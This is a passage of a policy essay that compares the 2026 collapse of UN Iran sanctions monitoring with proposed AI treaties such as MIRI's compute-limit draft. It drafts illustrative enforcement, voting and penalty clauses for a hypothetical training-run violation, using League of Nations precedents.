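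The Council was also supposed to have a panel of independent experts to investigate violations, but it never had one. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, explains that the members must approve the experts by consensus and had failed to do so for a year. On 17 September 2026 eleven members supported an American draft to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it. *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports Russia's argument that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry took the Iranian nuclear question off the Council's agenda.

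On 1 October the British ambassador told the General Assembly that the UN sanctions on Iran remained "fully in force" and bound every member, though she admitted that the Security Council's work would be harder without the panel of experts (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel of Experts Veto*, 2026). The same day, Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States was looking for another way to monitor the sanctions. The Associated Press mentions one model, the monitoring team that several governments formed after Russia vetoed the UN's panel on North Korea in 2024. League members bypassed their own institutions in much the same way in 1935.

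The reverse vote prevented a veto from blocking the return of the sanctions, but it did not protect the bodies meant to enforce them. The committee and the choice of experts depended on consensus, and renewing the panel took an ordinary vote, which could be vetoed.

### From judging the breach to judging the trigger

Iran denies that it broke the agreement, but that dispute now has little effect on the outcome. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. A day later, Russia and China were resisting an effort to revive the sanctions committee, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026), and a week after that they vetoed the panel. A further finding against Iran could not change their position, because they disputed whether the 2025 notification had any legal effect.

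States, then, have largely moved from judging for themselves whether a breach has occurred to judging whether sanctions have been validly triggered. Like Mexico in 1964, Russia and China denied that the sanctions were valid; they did not claim that a member may ignore valid Council sanctions. No body could give a binding ruling on the question. Russia and China could veto any resolution confirming that the sanctions had returned, and Britain, France or the United States could veto one declaring that they had not. The International Court of Justice could give an advisory opinion if the Council or the General Assembly asked for one, but it would not be binding.

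The position is still better than under resolution 4 of 1921 in two ways. First, governments have no acknowledged right to decide whether Security Council sanctions exist, whereas a government that denied a breach under resolution 4 was using an acknowledged right. Second, the question is easier to answer, because there are records of whether a state belonged to the agreement, whether it sent a notification and how the Council voted, and nobody has to work out which army fired first.

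In practice this may not help much, because the governments that refuse to recognise the sanctions include some whose compliance matters most. China and Russia can offer Iran markets, weapons and banks, so their refusal could do far more harm than a small country's. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, told the Council in September 2026 that the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners.

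The failed American attempt of 2020 also suggests that the Secretariat's conduct matters more than Resolution 2231 implies. The resolution did not authorise UN officials to rule on whether a notification was valid, but they still had to decide whether to restore the sanctions list. They left it alone in 2020, when nearly the whole Council opposed the United States, and restored it in 2025, when most members accepted that year's notification.

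## Enforcement clauses in proposed AI agreements, 2024–2026

No government has signed a treaty that limits how powerful AI systems may become, so researchers and campaigners have written all the proposed enforcement clauses for one. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted an early version based partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The cap would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model.

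In 2024, the campaign group ControlAI published "A Narrow Path", which called for an international system to prevent the development of superintelligence. "Chips for Peace", by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposed the same year that the United States and its allies use their control of the AI chip supply to bring other countries under common safety rules.

Later authors have set more exact limits but usually written less about who decides whether a state has broken them. Some leave this out on purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institution that settles disputes and punishes violations, and the technical means of checking, and covers only the last.

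### A numerical limit on training

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council.

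Under Article IV, no party may let anyone in its territory train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit allows.

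Owners must also keep any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer could hardly break the training limit in the time available without also breaking this rule.

These tests are much clearer than "resort to war". Article II also removes the need to prove motive, because development that exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The Geneva Protocol used the same kind of presumption against aggressors.

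The draft is less exact about research. Article VIII restricts work that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, and experts could easily disagree about whether a particular project does that. Aguirre (2023) argued in *Keep the Future Human* that definitions of forbidden development should be "as crisp as possible". A ban on this kind of research probably cannot meet that standard, though a limit in FLOP does.

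### Two superpowers that must agree

Scher and colleagues propose two ways to respond to a violation. The more orderly one, Article XI, starts with a complaint. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the dispute, the complaining state can take it to the Executive Council.

Under the main clause, if the Executive Council "determines there was a violation of the Agreement", it may require more monitoring or make the offender give up AI hardware. It may also "call for sanctions" or recommend the stronger measures in Article XII. The draft specifies that the Council decides whether a violation occurred, but it states no duty for other parties to impose the sanctions the Council calls for.

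The Council also decides by consensus, and the draft has no equivalent of the 1921 amendment that would have excluded an accused member's vote. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, China could block the finding.

Either power could also block a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, because it requires the same consensus. This matters less than it seems, because each would run its own intelligence operation against the other and receive everything the coalition's technical staff collected. China would therefore find it hard to hide a breach from Washington, even though it could stop the Council from declaring one.

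Suppose instead that American intelligence finds an undeclared data centre in State F, a smaller party, with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. At half its theoretical speed, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, before State F's five days to explain ran out. If Washington and Beijing agree, they can order an inspection, and State F must open the site within 24 hours, but it also has to approve the inspectors. If Beijing doubts the evidence, there is no inspection and no finding.

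By then the training run may be finished. That would not necessarily be a disaster, since the proposal deliberately sets the limit below the size of several existing models. But even a quick diplomatic procedure could not prevent a single violation, which is why the proposal does not rely on Article XI alone.

### Permission to act on "credible evidence"

Article XII applies "where there is credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in violation of the main limits, or is about to. In that case "a State Party may undertake Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate". Such actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Milder measures such as trade sanctions and visa bans must come first, except in emergencies.

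Like Article 16, the draft does not specify who decides when the penalty applies, so each government has to judge for itself whether the evidence is credible. Article XII also uses the verb "may", which makes the whole penalty optional, including a trade embargo. Under Article 16, only military help was optional.

The main obligation falls on the states not taking the action, which under paragraph 8 do not retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions. The government that strikes judges the evidence for doing so. Whether the strike was measured is again a matter of opinion, and the draft leaves each of the other states to decide, including the one whose data centre has just been destroyed.

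The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can penalise the state that took it. Because this decision also needs consensus, the review would restrain every party except the two with the most power to act, at least while they are the Council's only members.

Protective Action has a much better defined end than measures under Article 16. A state that takes it must publish its conditions for stopping, and must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the offender has verifiably given up its chips, or when the acting state itself concludes that the threat is over. Sanctions under Article XI have no equivalent rule.

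Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in Article XI in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before using force, but they concede that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They stated the threat of force explicitly, though many agreements leave it unstated, because they consider deterrence essential and because an explicit clause can also set limits on force. They kept the Council small so that it could act quickly and because they think no agreement could work without both powers.

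The legal basis for force is weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The parties could promise not to retaliate against one another, but under Article 103 of the Charter, their UN obligations would still prevail over the new treaty. A country that never joined would not have consented to its terms. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, acknowledges that its drafters were "not well-versed in international law".

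They also cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, though they acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work.

### Penalties imposed in unison

The proposal closest to Article 16, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, is for countries other than the United States and China. It describes a coalition that would pressure both superpowers into accepting limits and inspections like MIRI's. Coalition members would agree in advance on a series of red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty. These would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

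The measures would take effect "in a predictable manner, in unison by all participants", so every participant would be obliged to impose them. This is meant to let outsiders know exactly what penalty would follow from crossing each line, and to make any retaliation fall on the whole coalition rather than only on whichever member acts first.

Penalties fixed in advance should prevent the "whittling down" that Jordan predicted in 1938. The graduated scale also avoids the immediate total embargo that League members found impossible to carry out.

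The summary does not specify who decides that a state has crossed a red line. This gap matters more when states must act simultaneously than under MIRI's Article XII, which lets one government act alone on its own view. Thirty governments cannot impose an embargo together unless they agree that its condition has been met and on what day. A state would not announce a secret research programme the way Italy announced its invasion of Ethiopia in its 1935 communiqués.

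The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The authors chose this threshold because a group could reach it without a superpower and still apply some pressure, and because members would avoid heavy costs while they were few. They expect trade restrictions to make membership more attractive as the group grows.

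A coalition of the minimum size would still leave up to 80 per cent of the world economy outside. The prospect of American sales was enough to deter the League's much larger membership from an oil embargo on Italy. The United States could also break up the coalition by offering favourable terms to members, or threatening them, one at a time. A co-author has acknowledged that the first version does not deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. But the remaining members would also have to impose those penalties, just after seeing that a member could leave.

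The summary also acknowledges that even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is close and will bring it total victory. It therefore claims a right of self-defence in extreme cases, which raises the same legal difficulty as in the MIRI draft.

### Chips that need permission to run

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for AI chips. A chip would need a licence to run and would shut itself down when it reached its permitted amount of computation. After a violation, enforcement "could include revoking offline compute licenses, triggering chip self-deactivation" or restricting trade.

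The words "could include" make every item on the list optional. The proposed institutions are modeled on those of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA reports violations and the Security Council can respond. If an AI agreement copied that arrangement exactly, a permanent member could veto penalties against itself.

Other researchers would give the switches directly to the parties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a scheme in which states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Like the reverse vote on Iran, the scheme changes what happens when governments fail to agree, in this case by stopping the computers. It would solve the League's problem of getting reluctant members to act, but a government that was mistaken, or merely wanted leverage in a trade dispute,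 could shut down a rival that had done nothing wrong.

Scher and colleagues mention shared "killswitches" and chips that need approval from several countries as possible ways to make withdrawal harder, but they left both out of their draft. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international proposals depend on methods of metering chips and verifying their use that do not yet meet the standard a treaty would need.

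| Question | MIRI draft, Article XI | MIRI draft, Article XII | Middle-powers plan | Pause-button plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the breach? | The United States and China together | Nobody named | Nobody named in the summary | Modelled on the IAEA and the Security Council |
| What must the others do? | Nothing; the Council may call for sanctions | Nothing, except tolerate "measured" action | Impose the agreed penalty | Not specified |
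| When? | After a finding, with no deadline for making one | At once in an emergency, otherwise after milder steps | When someone crosses a red line | Not specified |
| With what measures? | Monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions | Sabotage, seizure or military force | Export controls, rising to economic isolation | Chip shutdown or trade restrictions |
| Who may be excused? | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody | Not specified |

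### Whether penalties would keep the major powers out

The most common objection to all these plans is that the states that matter most would never join. In the 1930s, Lord Cranborne raised the same objection to a coercive League.

Finke argues that governments may change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI much faster than about most subjects, so they will probably prefer an agreement they can leave. They are more likely to break one that takes away too much of their freedom. Finke thinks that without working switches on the chips, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, since other states could do little to hurt them materially.

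The disagreement is clearest over withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must remove or disable its large groups of chips. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves.

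Each rule has a serious drawback. A state that can leave in four months with its data centres intact can avoid most penalties by leaving before it breaks the limits. But a state may refuse to join if it would have to dismantle its AI industry to leave, especially the United States, which would already be giving up its lead over China under the draft. Which danger is greater depends on how frightened governments are. Finke points out that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk.

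*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. This questions the assumption behind the objection, that a pause must be against a state's own interest. If the paper is right, penalties would mainly have to reassure states that already wanted to stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had defended the assumption by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a path to superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment, soon after a public call to prohibit it. Alibaba's plans do show that at least one important company did not expect a ban.

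Recent diplomacy offers some evidence, but only about much weaker agreements. In February 2026 a summit in Spain produced a declaration on military AI that imposed no penalties, but China and the United States still declined to endorse it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 supporters, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's text. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that some countries hesitated because of tensions between Washington and its European allies.

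In September, the members of the G20, the group of the largest economies, did unanimously endorse a text, a set of American guidelines called the Carolina Principles. According to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), these are not binding and advise governments against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that China and Russia signed too. The text that governments could most easily agree on was thus one that no foreign official would enforce. That supports Finke's emphasis on sovereignty, but neither text involved governments giving up anything they valued in return for protection from a danger they feared.

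### What governments have accepted so far

The first international treaty on AI contains nothing like these penalties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention in May 2024. The convention requires parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit how powerful a model may be. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the convention does not cover national defence or most research and development, and that parties need not apply it to activities protecting national security. A secret military training run would therefore fall outside it.

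Governments report to a Conference of the Parties, which monitors how they carry out the convention. Under Article 29, they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. No body can make a binding finding of breach, and the other parties are not required to respond to a breach.

Even on these terms, governments have been slow to commit. According to the Longterm Wiki, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. The European Union was the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026, two years after the convention was adopted (Council of Europe 2026). The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so three members still had to ratify.

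Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which is closer in subject to the MIRI draft. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to agree on it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching the point where machines build their successors with little human involvement. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government's AI Security Institute had just warned him that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

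The Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain has announced principles rather than treaty articles, with no penalty for breaking them and no procedure for deciding whether a state has broken them. Incident reports and independent checks could produce the evidence such a procedure would need. But Britain has endorsed the Carolina Principles, which makes it awkward for Britain to ask for a new international inspectorate. Existing national bodies, such as its own institute, could do the checking without contradicting the Carolina Principles.

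Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. That order may help Burnham negotiate, since other countries can shape the rules before Britain fixes its own. But it risks repeating the League members' mistake of promising action before their own laws allowed it.

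India might be sympathetic. According to the Deccan Herald, its prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for a "global compact on AI" with effective human oversight at an earlier G20 summit in Johannesburg, despite the American government's strong opposition to international oversight. That opposition is still the main obstacle. In September, *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) described President Trump as rejecting the global rules Burnham was seeking.

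By 4 December the plan was being discussed as a "coalition of the willing". Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on a Politico story, says that Britain has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a very tight timetable. A coalition without the United States or China could agree on stricter rules more easily, but most of the companies training the most powerful models would be outside it.

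## Drafting an enforcement clause for an AI treaty

A few extra sentences in Article 16 could have settled much of the argument over it. A treaty limiting AI training would raise the same issues, and a hypothetical violation shows what those sentences might say.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. Nine parties sit on its governing Council, including State G, where inspectors monitor a data centre with 5,000 H100 chips. Their instruments show that the chips ran at about 40 per cent of full speed for ten days, or roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. State G accepts the figure but says the chips were answering customers' questions with an existing model, which the treaty allows. The inspectors doubt this because the chips exchanged far more data than such work needs. Scher and colleagues note that training with the algorithms of 2025 takes much higher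 bandwidth than running a finished model. On day 1 the inspectors report a probable violation, and State G denies it.

### What counts as a violation

League members acted quickly against Italy, when they only had to compare dates, but they never decided that Japan's undeclared war in Manchuria was a "resort to war". The enforcement clause of an AI treaty should therefore rely on facts that inspectors can record.

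A count of operations is such a fact if somebody can check it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU's AI Act, the American executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary system all lacked an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report.

In State G's case, both sides agree on the count but not on what the chips were doing. The treaty can make this easier to settle by treating certain kinds of obstruction as violations in themselves, such as disconnecting a camera, keeping inspectors out for more than 24 hours, or not letting them rerun a declared job. If State G was serving customers, a rerun of part of the work should match its records. Refusing the rerun would already be a violation, so nobody would have to prove what the chips were doing. The Geneva Protocol identified aggressors by their refusals in much the same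 way.

A secret site would be harder to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Inspectors might never find 5,000 chips in an ordinary-looking warehouse, and if they did, they would probably have no record of past use. The treaty should therefore make an undeclared cluster of that size a violation whatever its owner uses it for.

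Rutgers warned in 1928 that rigid criteria might force the League to declare a breach while mediation could still succeed. Delaying penalties after a breach is found would largely meet his objection. A fixed compute limit also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that computation for leading models doubles about every six months. Developers may also be able to get around a limit by splitting a training run between sites or by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The treaty can keep the limit current by letting a technical body revise it for future training runs, but not for one already under investigation.

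### Who decides whether State G broke the limit

Article 16 did not assign anyone to decide whether a member had broken the Covenant, and in 1921 the Assembly left that decision to each member. An AI treaty could also leave the decision to each member, or it could require a binding vote or a reverse vote. The three clauses below illustrate these options and are much shorter than real treaty articles. In them, "the listed measures" are penalties set out in an annex.

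Suppose five of the other eight Council members believe the inspectors, two believe State G, and one is undecided. One of State G's supporters is State H, which makes most of the memory chips State G buys.

Illustration 1, individual judgment:

> Within 14 days of an inspectors' report, each party shall decide whether a violation has occurred and publish its reasons. A party that finds a violation shall apply the listed measures within 7 days.

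The five governments that accept the inspectors' findings must act. State H publishes its reasons for finding no violation and keeps selling memory chips. The clause is stricter than resolution 4 of 1921, which set no deadline and did not require reasons, but it still gives nobody the power to overrule State H.

Illustration 2, a binding vote:

> Within 14 days of an inspectors' report, the Council shall vote on whether a violation has occurred. The accused party has no vote. If six members find a violation, every party shall apply the listed measures within 7 days.

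The five votes are one short, so no party has to do anything. If the undecided government had voted yes, State H would have had to stop its sales despite voting no.

Illustration 3, a reverse vote:

> Every party shall apply the listed measures from the 21st day after an inspectors' report, unless six Council members vote before then to stop them. The accused party has no vote.

State G's two supporters vote to stop the measures, but they need four more votes. All parties, including State H, have to apply the penalties.

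With the same eight opinions, the duty to act therefore falls on the governments that believe the inspectors, on nobody, or on everybody.

Governments might well refuse to let other states decide a question that so closely affects their security. The Dutch and British took that position in 1921, and it had an advantage, since an attacker's friends on the Council could release only themselves from the duty to impose sanctions. A treaty can keep some of that advantage while naming a decision-maker. The Åland Islands convention of 1921, which Rutgers reprinted in his memorandum, obliged its parties to help carry out any measures that the League Council adopted unanimously, not counting the accused state's vote. If the Council reached only a two-thirds majority, each party was "entitled to take" the measures but did not have to. In the second illustration, a similar fallback at five votes would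 let the five governments lawfully cut off State G, though they could not bind State H.

Under the reverse vote, the inspectors' report alone starts the countdown, so both State G and its rivals would have good reason to put pressure on the inspectors. Relying on their report is still safer than the procedure for Iran, which any participating government could start. The treaty should at least make the inspectors publish their measurements and their degree of confidence, along with State G's reply.

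### How often each voting rule would produce penalties

If the eight Council members decide independently and each has a 90 per cent chance of favouring penalties, the probability that all eight favour them is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent, so at least one government is quite likely to object. If six votes are enough, penalties are blocked only if at least three governments object, which is unlikely. The chances of exactly six, seven and eight votes are about 15, 38 and 43 per cent, for a total of about 96 per cent.

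If each of the eight members has a 50 per cent chance of favouring penalties, they can vote in 256 equally likely ways. Only one is unanimous for penalties, and 37 include at least six votes for them. Under the reverse vote, if every member who does not favour penalties votes to stop them, the penalties fail in only 37 of the 256 cases.

| Rule | Each member 90% likely to favour penalties | 50% likely | 20% likely |
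|---|---|---|---|
| All eight must agree | 43% | 0.4% | Under 0.001% |
| Six of eight must agree | 96% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Penalties apply unless six vote to stop them | Over 99.9% | 86% | 20% |

Unanimity risks paralysis, but the reverse vote could lead to penalties against a state that did nothing wrong. The last column can also describe a false alarm, where State G is innocent and each member has only a 20 per cent chance of being misled by the report. State G would almost never be penalised under the six-vote rule, but would be penalised one time in five under the reverse vote.

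Which rule is better depends on why governments vote no. If they vote on the evidence, each might support penalties 90 per cent of the time against a guilty state and 20 per cent of the time against an innocent one. With those figures, a rule requiring six votes out of eight misses only 4 per cent of real violations and hardly ever punishes an innocent state.

The case for a reverse vote is much stronger when governments believe the report but do not want to act on it. If fear of losing trade with State G lowers the chance that each member votes to punish a real violation to 50 per cent, the six-vote rule fails about 86 per cent of the time. League members often behaved this way, as over Japan's war in China in 1938.

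Real governments would not decide independently. Allies often vote alike, and all eight governments would read the same report, so one error in it could mislead them together. Suppose the Council splits into two blocs of four, each with a 50 per cent chance of favouring penalties. Either bloc can prevent six votes, so the chance of penalties under the six-vote rule is 25 per cent, the same as under unanimity. Under the reverse vote it is 75 per cent. If all eight followed one government, the chance would be 50 per cent under every rule. The 96 per cent figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a treaty whose members mostly side with either Washington or Beijing.

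### Separating the finding from the penalty

A government that must cut off trade as soon as it acknowledges a violation has a strong reason not to acknowledge it. This was probably one reason League members never called the conquest of Manchuria a resort to war. An AI treaty could have the Council vote on the facts first and choose most of the penalties afterwards.

In 1938, Britain and others wanted to be able to recognise a breach without having to respond. An AI treaty can prevent this by attaching a short list of measures to every finding of a breach and giving its Council discretion only to go further.

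Some steps do not require a finding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes escalating responses to ambiguous evidence, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, owners must switch off their chips if the technical body cannot get enough assurance that the chips are doing permitted work.

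In the example, the inspectors might ask for job records on day 2, rerun part of the work on day 4 and, if they are still unsure, order the 5,000 chips switched off on day 6. The chips would have cost about $156 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025, so an unnecessary pause would be expensive. The treaty could compensate the owner if the inspectors later clear State G. A pause still does much less damage than a mistaken embargo, and it keeps the chips from being used for another forbidden run while the Council deliberates.

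The pause also gives the inspectors time to find out who was responsible. A private company may have rented the chips and lied about its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a duty to report, since a cloud provider or host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation before foreign inspectors do. The penalties could fall on the company alone if State G reports it promptly, but they should fall on State G if it knew and kept quiet.

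### Minimum measures and a deadline

Article 16 required League members to impose a total embargo at once. The 1921 resolutions let them choose their measures, and in 1935 members imposed sanctions on Italy without cutting off its oil. An AI treaty could require fewer measures than Article 16, as long as they include the ones that matter most to the violator.

A state needs chips to train powerful models, and *How to Catch a GPU* describes a highly concentrated supply chain for them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The League needed dozens of governments to put pressure on Italy, but a handful of governments could stop most deliveries of new AI chips.

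Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members can normally buy AI chips from one another, but there is a presumption against selling them to outsiders. The simplest minimum penalty would be to treat State G as an outsider. This would work slowly because the chips State G already owns would last a few years. The list should therefore also stop it from renting computing power abroad and keep the suspect cluster switched off.

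Resolution 10 of 1921 held that nobody could settle the details of an embargo beforehand because each case would differ. That was reasonable for a general trade embargo that might apply to any country. It is less convincing for an AI treaty, under which states would punish a narrow class of violations mainly by withholding one type of product.

The illustrations allow 21 days between the inspectors' report and the penalties. The League's trade bans on Italy took effect 46 days after the invasion. Even 21 days is twice as long as State G's suspected training run. The penalties would therefore mainly deter the next violation, and only the inspectors' pause could interrupt one in progress.

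### National laws before the first case

Countries cannot meet a deadline for imposing sanctions if their customs officers have no legal power to enforce them. In 1921 the League Assembly only urged members to pass the necessary laws, and several were still waiting for their parliaments to act more than three months after Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935.

An AI treaty could make these laws a condition of membership. A state would gain the right to buy chips from other members only after giving its officials the power to stop a chip shipment, suspend a cloud customer's access and shut down a data centre. A yearly exercise would test whether the officials could do all three within seven days.

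Parliaments may object to granting such powers without knowing which country the government will use them against. That objection would be strong if the treaty allowed any penalty the Council chose. Parliaments can more easily accept a law that covers only the listed measures, lapses if the state leaves the treaty, and requires ministers to report each use.

### Exemptions and who pays for them

In 1921 the Assembly feared that one exemption would lead to many, yet it allowed postponements with no time limit. In 1938 Switzerland obtained a complete release, and other governments soon claimed the same freedom. One of the League's better exceptions was the small one for Yugoslavia's lignite during the sanctions on Italy. It specified the product, quantity and purpose, so other members could check whether Yugoslavia was keeping to it.

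An AI treaty could allow exceptions only in that form, with each one expiring after perhaps 90 days and requiring a vote in which the applicant does not take part. State H might ask to deliver a fixed number of memory chips for hospital equipment, but it could not exempt its whole industry.

State H would still lose a large customer. Under Article 16, League members promised to support one another but created no fund to pay for it, and the UN Charter gives such a state only the right to consult the Security Council. If the other members paid for part of the cancelled orders, State H would have less reason to refuse. Richer members might object to paying for chips that nobody received, and to giving State H a reason to exaggerate its losses. The treaty could reduce both problems by requiring members to cover only a fixed share of the cancelled orders, perhaps half, and by counting only orders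 signed before the inspectors' report.

### Controlling later reinterpretation

The 1921 resolutions were meant to last only until the amendments came into force. Governments never completed the ratifications, so the resolutions never expired. A government that preferred the looser rules could keep them by not ratifying the amendments.

An expiry date would reverse that incentive. Guidance on enforcement could lapse after two years unless the parties turned it into an amendment. New guidance also would not apply to a case already under investigation. Otherwise, State G's friends could propose a resolution on day 10 declaring that its work did not count as training.

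AI changes quickly, so a treaty that is too hard to adjust would soon be obsolete. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body change definitions and methods, subject to a veto by the Executive Council. The Council could also amend the articles by consensus, without ratification by the other parties. This would avoid the League's deadlock, but the United States and China, the Council's first members, could then agree to weaken the penalties for everyone. It seems safer to let experts adjust the numbers and methods but require ratification for changes to who must impose penalties, when, and with what measures.

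No wording can stop the parties from changing a treaty if they all agree. A rule on guidance can only prevent some of them from loosening it while the rest still expect it to apply.

### Ending the penalties

League members lifted the sanctions on Italy while it still occupied Ethiopia, because they had not agreed on a condition for ending them. The UN had the opposite problem over Iraq, because a single veto could keep sanctions in force. An AI treaty could specify the condition for lifting sanctions and who certifies that the violator has met it. The sanctions would end 30 days after certification unless six Council members voted to keep them.

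State G might have to keep the 5,000 chips off or under continuous monitoring for 90 days and surrender the model it trained. Inspectors can check the chips, but they can't be sure that State G has surrendered every copy of the model, because it could have copied the files before they arrived. State G might therefore keep what it gained by its violation, as Italy did.

Finke describes a similar trade-off in deciding when to relax the limits of an AI treaty as a whole. A condition that captures the danger is often hard to verify, while one that is easy to verify may miss it. For State G, the best compromise is probably to lift the trade penalties once inspectors have verified what they can, but continue closer inspections for several years. These inspections would put little burden on the other members and make it riskier for State G to run the forbidden model on a large scale.

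### Whether strict clauses keep states out

A treaty with all these provisions would be much stricter in practice than Article 16 was, and governments might refuse to join. The best statistics on this come from environmental treaties, and they conflict.

*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) analysed ratifications of 211 global environmental agreements. Fewer countries ratified agreements with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference. Agreements with a procedure for settling disputes had about 29 per cent more ratifications. Those that offered general assistance to members had 79 per cent more, and the increase was far larger for those that offered assistance to developing countries.

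These results offer some hope for a strict AI treaty, but Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the enforcement provisions in their sample are "probably little more than nominal". Governments may not have minded them because they expected nobody to use them. The study also probably underestimates how much specific obligations, and perhaps enforcement provisions, deter governments from joining, because negotiators may already have weakened a text to attract more members.

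Two of the same researchers, Spilker and Koubi, found less encouraging results when they studied the ratification decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, and less likely to ratify when approval required a legislative supermajority. An AI treaty would face the second obstacle in the United States, where the Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote.

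An AI treaty can hardly do without specific obligations, since a vague limit on training would be nearly impossible to enforce, but it can offer members more in return. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, industrialised countries pay into a fund that helps poorer members give up harmful chemicals. Access to chips and compensation for lost sales could serve a similar purpose. Bernauer and colleagues also found that the effect of dispute settlement was clearest when a treaty sent disputes to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice. This supports having independent judges, rather than the Council, decide whether State G broke the limit, if they could do so within 14 days.

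The number of members matters less for an AI treaty than for an environmental one, because a few countries make the chips and train the most powerful models. A treaty with 150 members would achieve little without those countries.

### What wording cannot do

If State G is a great power, even a well-drafted clause may not deter it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responded to scholars who had noticed that states mostly obey treaties with little enforcement. The paper compared these states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. Governments may comply so well because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

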